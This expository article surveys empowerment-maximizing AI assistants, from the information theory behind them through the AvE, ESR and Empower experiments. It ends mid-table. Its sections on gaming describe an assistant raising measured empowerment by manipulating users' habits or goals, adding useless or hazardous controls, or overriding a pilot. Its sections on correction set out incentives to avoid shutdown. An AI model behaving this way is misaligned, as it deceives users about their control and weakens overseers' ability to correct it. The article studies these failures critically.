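# AI assistants that maximize human empowerment, and how optimizers can game the objective

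## What empowerment measures and why an assistant might maximize it

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a number that measures how much control an agent has over its own future. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Researchers first used empowerment to give simple artificial agents something to pursue when nobody had set them a task. Some later applied it to AI assistants. Such an assistant estimates the empowerment of the person it serves and picks actions that raise it, and the person decides what to do with the extra control. An assistant's principal is the person or group that it should serve and that has the authority to correct it.

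### The trouble with guessing goals

The more familiar design has the assistant infer what a person wants from their actions and then help them get it. Its formal version is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine try to maximize the same reward but only the human knows what the reward is. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways the inference can fail. The assistant may have a wrong model of how people behave and so misread their actions, or the person's real goal may not be among the goals the assistant considers.

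They illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person heading to C. A robot that tries to guess the person's goal wrongly guesses B, so its help is useless. A robot that instead works out which doors would let the person reach more places opens B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C. The person can then reach C without the robot having to know that C was the goal.

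People's goals are also hard to infer. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), people may pursue their goals poorly, not know what those goals are, or change their preferences. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point to arguments that nobody can reliably identify a person's actual goals.

The alternative starts from the observation that control helps with almost any goal. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives several examples. Money lets a person take up more activities. High rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates. In the board game Othello, a player should seek positions with more available moves, other things being equal. The paper's rule of thumb is that someone who does not know what to do should pick actions that lead to more status, money or control.

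An assistant that does not know what its principal wants is in a similar position, so the rule seems to carry over. The analogy is imperfect because an assistant with no idea of the goal can't tell when to stop collecting options and use one, as a person can. Du and colleagues also concede that inferring the goal works better than maximizing empowerment when the list of candidate goals is short and contains the right one.

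### Mutual information and channel capacity

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a person at a panel of buttons presses one button, A, and a new state, S′, follows. The panel's wiring determines p(s′|a), the probability of each next state given each button.

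Mutual information, written I(A;S′), is the average amount by which seeing the result reduces an observer's uncertainty about the button. The unit is the bit: one bit is the gap between two equally likely possibilities and certainty. The formula is

I(A;S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of buttons and results, and p(s′) is the overall probability of a result. A pair contributes a lot when the result is much likelier after that button than it is in general.

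This value depends on p(a), the person's habits. Someone who presses the same button every time produces zero mutual information however good the panel is, because an observer learns nothing from the result. Klyubin and colleagues removed the habits by borrowing channel capacity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. In their version the actions are the message, the world is the channel, and the agent's later sensor reading is what comes out at the far end. Empowerment is therefore

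𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

and its n-step form replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and looks at the sensors when the sequence is over:

𝔈ₙ = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Standard algorithms can compute this maximum when the sets of actions and results are small. The computation required grows steeply with the number of steps, so developers of trained assistants use approximations.

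If an agent has four buttons that light four different lamps, the best p(a) gives each button a probability of 1/4. The lamp always identifies the button, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons instead light the same lamp, pressing all four equally often gives 1.5 bits, because the shared lamp comes on half the time. The maximum is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, reached by pressing those two buttons less often so that each of the three lamps comes on a third of the time. Three buttons with separate lamps would give the same empowerment, so the duplicate adds nothing. In an extreme case from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent has a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result, and its empowerment is zero.

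Unreliable controls can reduce empowerment by much more than their failure rate. With two buttons that each light a different lamp, perfect buttons would give 1 bit of empowerment. If each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, seeing the lamp leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which button was pressed, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If a misfire instead lit no lamp, the same 10% failure rate would leave 0.9 bits of empowerment, because a lit lamp would always identify the button. If each button always lit the wrong lamp, empowerment would again be a full bit, even if the user hadn't noticed the swap, because channel capacity measures what an ideally informed user could do with the buttons.

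When nothing is random, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach in n steps. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid where it can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step, log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 for two and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 for five. An immovable box slightly lowers the five-step figure for an agent close by, because it blocks some paths. A box the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate outcome. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest a way to include a predator. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

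If the agent cannot perceive the pushable box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. In the original definition, S is what the agent senses, which may be much less than the state of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defend this choice in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, with the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any consequence, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The choice of sensors also determines which outcomes count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives one result if the agent senses only the visible page, and two if it also feels its hands.

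The formula doesn't distinguish outcomes people would want from outcomes nobody would. Heitzig and Potham's main objection is that channel capacity therefore has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. Their own goal-based measure agrees with channel capacity in the simplest case, where a person who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The two measures differ once people make mistakes.

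### From the agent's control to the person's

In the early work, an agent raised its own empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, stress that empowerment ranks states and does not prescribe the actions used to compute it. A robot may favour a spot beside a cliff because jumping is one more action available there. It will not jump, because it would have few options at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, it keeps a little further back.

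Their proposal was to have a robot apply the same calculation to the human beside it. They wanted a substitute for the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots at the time could not interpret a word like "harm", and even lawyers argue over what it covers. The first half of that argument has aged, given what language models can now do with an instruction. The second half has not. Salge and Polani replaced the words with three channel capacities:

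| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | the person's | the person's | First (prevent harm) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the person's | the robot's | Second (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | the robot's | the robot's | Third (self-protection) |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but doesn't damage the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes it moves there and lets the person past. The robot has this incentive only when the person is close enough to the beam to use the gap. Human empowerment is low when the robot is right beside the person, because its body gets in the way, and the robot's exact position makes no difference when it is far from the person.

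Transfer empowerment rises when the robot responds consistently to the person. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and the score is high wherever there is a clear line of sight. Salge and Polani hope that people would learn such patterns and use gestures to command the robot. But they acknowledge that this is some distance from obedience, because the score doesn't depend on which response goes with which gesture, and a robot that reliably went left when waved to the right would score just as well.

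They discuss three ways to combine the quantities. A strict ranking like Asimov's would in practice ignore everything below human empowerment, because some tiny gain in human empowerment is nearly always available. A weighted sum, w₁𝔈(human) + w₂𝔈(transfer) + w₃𝔈(robot), avoids this but leaves the weights arbitrary. In their dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion that maximized such a sum saved itself first, let the player take a minor wound, and then killed both enemies, a trade the player might well accept. Their third suggestion is to maximize human empowerment alone over a long enough horizon. A robot with a good model of the future would then keep itself working and responsive, because a broken or unresponsive robot would leave people with less control later.

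This last suggestion is a conjecture, and their simulations look only a few steps ahead, which is a serious limit. Salge and Polani compare it with environmental law, which restricts what people may do now to prevent damage later. A robot that looks three steps ahead would see only the restriction. Their calculation also fixes each sequence of actions at the start, with no reaction to later events, so it leaves out much of what people and robots do together.

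### Correction and its incentives

The same simulations contain a small conflict over an off switch. A safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever it comes too close to the person. At that distance, transfer empowerment rises because the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. Robot empowerment starts to fall at the same distance, and drops to zero inside it. Within the sum, transfer empowerment therefore rewards the robot for approaching the place where a human can stop it, while robot empowerment rewards it for staying away. Salge and Polani explain the conflict by treating control over a shared part of the world as a limited resource, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains there.

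The disposition the robot needs here is called corrigibility. The term, in this sense, comes from a report by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, the first three at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under their definition, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reproduces, a corrigible AI system goes along with any step its makers consider a correction, even though a rational agent has reasons by default to oppose being switched off or given new preferences. Those reasons do not require malice or a survival instinct, since a system that has been switched off can make no further progress on its task. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) repeat the standard argument that preserving itself, protecting its current goals and acquiring resources help a system achieve almost any final objective.

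The Othello argument also applies to the assistant. If control is useful for nearly every goal, it is useful for the assistant's goals too, so a designer who wants the human to have control has to arrange for that.

Corrigibility and empowerment appeal to researchers for much the same reason. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a neutral safety target that designers can use without specifying all of human value. Similarly, an assistant can maximize empowerment without learning all of human value. Potham and Harms combine the two ideas by giving the system the sole objective of empowering its principal to guide, correct and control it.

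*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous systems built on language models, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. It also points out that a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user may all have a claim on the same system, and that their interests can conflict. The simulations with one robot and one human do not include such conflicts.

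### Raising the score without the substance

A system that optimizes a stand-in measure hard enough can raise the score without producing what the measure was meant to represent. This is called gaming, and the system doesn't have to intend it.

Klyubin and colleagues gave a harmless example in 2005. A creature that lives in total darkness gains nothing from eyes, so selection for empowerment would remove them. But if the creature can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment keeps both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash is useless. In a less harmless example, Du and colleagues tested a software copilot in a lunar-lander game. The copilot helped people land when its reward included a small bonus for a rough stand-in for empowerment. When they set the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft stable and easy to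 steer but stopped it from landing.

An assistant that optimized harder could raise measured empowerment in four ways. The first is to change the person's goals. Klyubin's definition appears safe from this because the maximum over p(a) ignores what the person wants or habitually does. Measures based on actual behaviour lack that protection. For example, effective empowerment is the mutual information between later states and the actions a person takes, so it is zero for someone who always presses the first of four buttons. If the assistant persuades that person to press buttons at random, effective empowerment rises to 2 bits, even though the panel is the same.

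The assistant could also change the surroundings. Adding four buttons and four lamps takes the panel from 2 bits to 3, and the gain is the same if one of the new buttons starts a fire. Because S is what the person senses, the assistant can also add bits by showing the person consequences that were hidden before, or by building a display that shows a different picture for each keystroke and controls nothing else.

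The objective can also go wrong because the assistant acts on its own estimate of the person's control, and that estimate can be wrong. Salge and Polani describe how one assumption affected a game companion that maximized its own empowerment. The companion stayed out of the player's line of fire because its model treated every move by the player as equally likely, including a fatal shot. When researchers changed the model to assume a friendly player, the companion became less inclined to flee, although the player had not changed.

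## Assistants trained to increase a user's control

Researchers who trained assistants replaced channel capacity with measures that take less computation. The choice of replacement matters because training pushes an assistant to increase the replacement rather than channel capacity itself. Three systems from 2020 to 2024 ran in simple games and are now mostly of historical interest. A fourth, from 2025, suggests code to programmers.

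### The spread of final states

Du and colleagues built Assistance via Empowerment (AvE) on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. AvE adds a term to the reward that the task already supplies:

R = R(task) + c · 𝔈(human)

R(task) covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. 𝔈(human) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in the current state, and c is the weight on that estimate.

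In a small grid world they could estimate empowerment almost directly. The program simulated 1,000 sequences of moves from a state, counted the distinct final arrangements, and took the logarithm. Counting fails when positions are continuous because nearly every end state is unique, so in those cases they sampled a few random action sequences and used the variance of the final states. They compared this measure with the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum, and both peaked when the pendulum stood upright.

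Variance is a rough substitute for empowerment. It can't separate the spread in outcomes that a person causes from the spread that would happen anyway, so it tracks empowerment only if noise is low and about equal everywhere, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Variance also depends on how far apart outcomes are, so two distant outcomes can score higher than ten close together.

In the grid test, a simulated person walked greedily towards a goal, and blocks that only the assistant could move stood in the way. The test compared the empowerment-maximizing assistant with one that inferred the person's goal from a list of candidates. With four blocks around the person in the centre of the grid, the goal-inference assistant succeeded in all 100 trials when its list held two goals, one of them correct. It succeeded in 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and in 50% when every cell was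 a candidate. It typically failed by pushing a block onto the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal.

The assistant that counted end states and the one that used variance both succeeded every time, but they were slower. The person needed 4.8 steps on average with counting and 6.7 with variance, compared with 2.6 when goal inference from the short, correct list succeeded.

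The lunar-lander copilot was a harder test. The player must land a craft between two flags, and the copilot can override the player's thruster commands. The copilot received the craft's state and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the landing site. Its task reward still depended on landing at the right site, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a goal-based reward. The empowerment bonus came from the variance of the lander's final position over ten random action sequences.

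Du and colleagues first paired the copilot with deliberately flawed software pilots. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed 11.6% of its attempts when flying alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that also received the bonus. A pilot that steered sideways but never fired the main engine landed 0% alone, 2.8% with the ordinary copilot and 10.8% with the copilot that received the bonus. For a pilot that kept repeating its last action, the bonus made no real difference (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it).

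Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

The evidence that participants felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control of the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the lander but reduced their control over the side thrusters, which most of them could work with. This was a milder form of the hovering that too large a bonus produced.

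### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator in which it can play out imaginary moves. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. Its reward is the amount of choice open to another agent, which they call the leader. They defined choice in three ways, each easier to compute than the last:

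- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, meaning an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about where the leader will be.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The state includes the helper, so a helper could raise the entropy just by moving unpredictably. To prevent this, the entropy measure includes only the uncertainty that remains once the helper's own actions are known.

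Entropic choice is close to the mutual information between the leader's actions and the later state, which equals the entropy of that state minus the entropy that remains when the actions are known. The subtracted part is zero if the actions fully determine the state. But entropic choice uses the leader's own policy and does not search for the most informative way of acting. Immediate choice leaves out the outcome and assumes that every action leads to a different state.

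The leaders were all software agents. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. With a long enough look-ahead and enough weight on future reward, the helper learned to stand there. In a second grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. A helper with a short look-ahead that put a lot of weight on future reward stood in the corridor's entrance instead, because a leader inside a dead end has few choices. With a longer look-ahead, the helper no longer blocked the entrance.

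AvE was more sensitive to the length of the look-ahead. In the researchers' runs, it opened the door with look-aheads of two to five steps and left the corridor clear with one or two, so it passed both tests only with a two-step look-ahead.

Larger tasks used immediate choice to train the helpers. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader averaged 55% of its maximum immediate choice and 94% of its maximum reward with a cooperative partner, but 19% and 4% with a random one. A helper trained only on the leader's choice was about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the leader's choice shielded it from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers had trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because choice gave feedback at every step, while the leader's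 reward mostly came only after a capture. If so, the tag result shows the value of frequent feedback at least as much as the value of choice.

In another task, which involved no movement, a helper distributed three kinds of resource to two consumers who each wanted only two of them. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper distributed at random and 8% when it knew their rewards. With choice-based helpers, they failed between 7% and 8% of the time.

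In the foraging and tag games, the researchers computed immediate choice directly from the leader's policy. A real-world helper would have to estimate that policy from the leader's behaviour, which is one of the harder parts of learning by watching, and these results don't test it.

### Effective empowerment

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues trained their assistant on effective empowerment, which is the mutual information computed from actual behaviour without taking a maximum.

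To define it, take the current state sₜ and the human's action aₜ. Then draw a random number of steps, with near futures likelier than distant ones, and call the state at that point s⁺. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the draw tends to reach. At γ = 0.9 the average is about ten steps. Effective empowerment is

ℰ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

where E is the average over the ways the interaction could go. The sum means that an assistant gains by leading the person to states where their actions will matter later, even if they matter little now.

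This version needs only observed behaviour, with no guesses about people who act differently. Myers and colleagues also see the restriction as an advantage, because someone's usual behaviour is evidence of which futures they care about, and the assistant should favour those over futures that are merely reachable. The drawback is that the score now depends on the user's habits, which an assistant may be able to influence.

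They explain the measure with a geometric picture. Each action produces a probability distribution over future states, and these distributions are the corners of a shape, which is larger for a more empowered person. They equate mutual information with the distance from the shape's centre to its farthest corners. That is correct for channel capacity, where the person chooses actions in the most informative way. For ordinary behaviour, mutual information is an average distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action, so an action the person never takes adds nothing, even if its corner is far from the centre.

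#### Estimating it by matching

The sum contains probabilities of future states, which are hard to model directly when a state is an image. Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Their algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), works as follows:

1. Record what the human and the assistant do, and pair each moment with a state that came later.
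2. Train an encoder φ on the state and both agents' actions, and an encoder ψ on the later state, so that φ·ψ is high for real pairs and low for mismatched ones.
3. Train another encoder, φ′, in the same way but without the human's action.
4. Reward the assistant with (φ − φ′)·ψ.

After ideal training, the reward equals the logarithm of a ratio, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The ratio is the probability of the later state given the human's action, divided by its probability when the action is unknown. For example, if a state has a 60% chance of following this action and a 20% chance overall, the ratio is 3 and the reward is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average of these rewards is the mutual information between the action and the later state. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant, and the estimate and the assistant's behaviour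 keep changing in response to each other.

#### The link to reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between effective empowerment and what the person gets. They make three main assumptions. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better actions more often, with a number β for how reliably. The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution over possible rewards for states, so no state is favoured in advance. And every state must be reachable under some pair of policies. If γ is then close enough to 1,

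√ℰ ≤ (β/e) · J

where e ≈ 2.718 and J is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turned around, this gives a minimum for the reward: J ≥ (e/β)√ℰ. If ℰ is 0.01 (in the natural-logarithm units of the proof) and β is 1, average reward is at least 0.27. If β is 10, the minimum is 0.027.

The proof first bounds effective empowerment by how much the person's actions reveal about their reward function. It then uses the fact that a Boltzmann-rational person acts at random when all actions are equally good, so their actions can reveal a lot about their goals only if those actions affect the reward.

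This result is weaker than "more empowerment means more reward". An assistant could raise the guaranteed minimum while lowering the actual reward, as long as the reward started well above that minimum. The guarantee also covers an average over all reward functions, most of which no person has, not the reward of any individual user.

The theorem applies in the limit as γ approaches 1, which creates another difficulty. In that limit, the later state is so far in the future that the current action no longer affects it. The two are linked only because the person's reward function influences both. The score therefore measures what actions reveal about the person's goals instead of what they cause.

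Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show why that distinction matters. They study how much information a person's path through the world gives about their goal. If someone rewires the controls so that every goal produces the wrong outcome, the amount of information stays the same, but the person achieves nothing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a Boltzmann-rational person would understand the new wiring and adapt to it, but it does show how heavily the theorem depends on the rationality assumption.

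#### Grid and kitchen results

The first experiment reused the block-moving task from AvE, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, but ESR learned more slowly. ESR did much better on the harder versions, where AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with images as input. The human was a program trained by imitation. Mean rewards in three kitchens were:

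| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR performed best in all three. The random assistant is the more informative comparison because it beat or roughly matched reward inference in each. ESR outperformed the random assistant by 21% to 40%.

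In one run in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead made the work somewhat slower. Myers and colleagues didn't test the assistant with real people, so it is unknown whether a real cook would want this.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

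*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to code completion. Programmers often complain that a coding assistant's suggestion starts well but continues past the point where they had a decision to make. The paper's method, Empower, trains a language model to stop at about that point.

It needs only existing programs. The procedure picks a random place in a program and hides what follows. A language model then reads the hidden text one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word) and gives the probability of each. The procedure keeps the longest stretch for which

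−log₂ P(stretch | program so far) < η

with η as a chosen threshold. Training then teaches the assistant to produce that stretch and stop. The model that supplies the probabilities does not see the programming problem, so it judges only what is predictable from the code already written.

The mutual information between a programmer's next token and the future text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If a language model can predict the token, its entropy is low, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. An assistant that writes the predictable part can be called empowering because it leaves the programmer at a point where their next token has more influence.

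This procedure approximates the definition in several ways. Ellis and colleagues set γ to zero, so the measure covers only one step. They estimate entropy from one sample, using a language model in place of the programmer. They also apply an argument about single tokens to whole stretches of text. The procedure can also mistake unimportant text for a decision because the text is unpredictable. For example, a variable name can be hard to guess but have no effect on what the program does.

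For the simulated tests, they trained three small models on attempts at 4,138 competitive programming questions. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, had written the attempts, and it also played the programmer. In each round it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The comparisons were untrained models, some with a cap on suggestion length, and models trained on stretches of fixed or random length. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. These are the shares of 554 problems solved:

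| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are one to two percentage points, so five of the six gains are clear, but the gain for Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.3-70B is not. Empower also led on a score that gives a solution less credit the more text the programmer had to read or write. Acceptance rates favored Empower less consistently. Llama-3.3-70B accepted suggestions from untrained models with a ten-token cap more often than Empower's. The comparisons did not include the simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how much any of the assistants helped.

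Eighteen people then tried two assistants in a double-blind study. One was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model with no extra training and a 20-token cap. Each participant worked on one problem for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

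Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.6 against 12.9). Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. These averages imply that each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. People evidently preferred an assistant that interrupted less, but the study doesn't show whether this was because Empower stopped at decision points. It had no comparison assistant that was equally brief but stopped at arbitrary places.

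The threshold, η, also differed. In the simulations it was 0.32, which keeps a stretch only while the model gives the whole stretch a probability above about 80%. In the human study it was 4, which lowers the requirement to about 6%. For a stretch of 20 tokens, the required average per token is 99% in the simulations and 87% in the human study. Ellis and colleagues chose the looser setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

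### How far the signals are from channel capacity

The panel with four buttons and four lamps shows how these signals differ. Suppose first that the panel works and the person presses buttons at random. Then suppose it works but the person always presses the first button. Finally, suppose the person presses at random but the panel is broken, so that a random lamp comes on whatever they press. The signals have these values, in bits except for variance:

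| Signal | Works, random presses | Works, always first button | Broken, random presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance of final states (AvE) | high | high | high |
| Entropic choice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Immediate choice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment (ESR) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpredictability of next press (Empower) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

AvE is unaffected by habit because it plays out random actions, but it gives the broken panel the maximum score. Effective empowerment is the only training signal here that detects the broken panel. It can underestimate a person's empowerment but not overestimate it, because the information in their actual behaviour can't exceed channel capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this bound for whole sequences of actions and states. The entropy measures can be too low or too high. These results assume perfect estimates, and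 a trained network adds its own errors, which an assistant might learn to exploit.

A more basic difference is that AvE, the choice-based helpers and ESR all try actions and keep those that raise the score, while Empower uses its score once, to select training text that the assistant then learns to imitate. Empower's assistant never searches for ways to increase a programmer's empowerment, so its good results are very weak evidence of what such a search would find.

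A better approximation to channel capacity wouldn't settle whether the assistant helps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which maximizing empowerment favours an interface with enormous influence over details that matter to no goal, even when another interface would let the person achieve any goal they might hold. Their work offers proofs and simulations but doesn't train a new assistant.

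### What the small tasks leave open

The assistants in these experiments could do little more than move blocks, stand on switches, fire thrusters, carry onions or offer text that the user could refuse. None could build new equipment or talk a user into different goals. The experimenters fixed the simulated users' goals. Most of the tests counted benefits to only one person, although *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes assistants that reduce the effect of a bystander's actions.

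The researchers also used the user's goal to tune the assistants, though the assistants themselves learned without being told it. Du and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001 because the craft landed most often at that weight. Franzmeyer and colleagues could see that a short look-ahead was a mistake because they knew where the apple was. Someone who deployed such an assistant because nobody could specify the user's goal could not check it this way.

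Even so, two of the systems scored well while helping the user poorly. The copilot hovered and the choice-based helper blocked the corridor, though each had only a handful of possible moves. Both failures were easy to see and disappeared when the researchers changed a setting. A stronger optimizer would have far more ways to raise the score, some of them harder to notice, and we can't tell from experiments this small how often it would use them.

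## Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes measuring a person's power by how many different goals they could reach, with less weight on goals they would often miss. Mutual information, by contrast, does not take goals into account. A reworked version of the paper from 2026 derives more of the formulas from axioms, which are conditions the two authors think a measure of power should meet.

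The assistant takes a list of goals that people might have and a model of how someone with each goal would behave. It then works out how often someone with each goal would succeed, without guessing which goal a particular person has. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued for judging people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

The calculation has four layers:

| Layer | What it measures | Formula |
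|---|---|---|
| C | One person's chance of reaching one goal, discounted for delay | 1 once the goal is reached, 0 if everything ends first, otherwise γₕ · E[C one step later] |
| I | One person's power | log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over possible goals |
| P | Everyone's power at one moment | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people |
| L | Everyone's power from now on | −log₂ E[(Σₜ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ] |

E is an average over the ways things could go. γₕ and γᵣ, both between 0 and 1, set how much later results count for the person and the assistant, respectively. The designer has to choose the values of the other Greek letters.

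### One goal at a time

A goal is a set of states, such as every state in which the person is at home. C is the probability that the person reaches the goal, multiplied by a discount factor γₕ for each step it takes. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has C = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If the person has a 50% chance of reaching it in ten steps and otherwise never does, C is about 0.45.

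The average in C covers the actions of a person who has that goal, the actions of other people (whose goals the assistant averages over), and the assistant's policy. An unlocked door therefore raises C only if the model predicts that the person would use it.

Six axioms narrow down this formula. One is that C is zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and another is that C depends only on how likely each next state is and on the value of C there. Heitzig and Potham prove that the axioms leave two functions open, one applied to C before averaging and one applied to the average. They chose the simplest pair, which leaves C unchanged and multiplies the average by γₕ, and call the choice pragmatic.

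### Adding up the goals

More of the formula for I follows from axioms. The sum comes mainly from an independence condition. If a person can reach a goal equally well in two situations, that goal should not affect which situation gives them more power.

Two further conditions together force the form C^ζ, with the exponent ζ above 1. First, Heitzig and Potham want it to count as a gain when one goal becomes harder to reach and an already easier goal becomes easier by the same amount, because they prefer a few reliable options to many unreliable ones. Second, they want the ranking of situations to stay the same when every goal is delayed equally.

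The logarithm comes from requiring that power over unrelated things adds up. Someone who controls a lamp with two settings and a radio with four stations can bring about eight combinations, so they should have 1 + 2 = 3 bits of power. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm somewhat arbitrary. The new additivity axiom explains what the logarithm does, but it is a weak independent argument for the formula because the formula came first.

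The proof also has a gap, because it treats C for a pair of unrelated goals as the product of their separate values. Suppose the person can reach each goal with certainty in one step, so each has C = γₕ. The pair also has C = γₕ, because the person reaches both goals in the same step, but the product would be γₕ². Power therefore adds up exactly only without discounting, although the error is small when γₕ is close to 1.

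The axioms allow any ζ greater than 1. The paper favours ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks among the k outcomes with equal probability whatever the person does, then I = (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which at ζ = 2 is −log₂ k. Full control by the person and full control by chance are then equally far from zero. This symmetry doesn't establish how much people value reliability, and several results below depend heavily on ζ.

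### How the measure differs from channel capacity

The following values assume a perfectly rational person who knows what two buttons do and makes a single choice. Each outcome is a possible goal, there is no discounting, and ζ = 2.

| What the two buttons do | Channel capacity (bits) | I (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each brings about its own outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Each tosses a coin between two outcomes of its own | 1 | 0 |
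| Each lights its own lamp, but the other lamp 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
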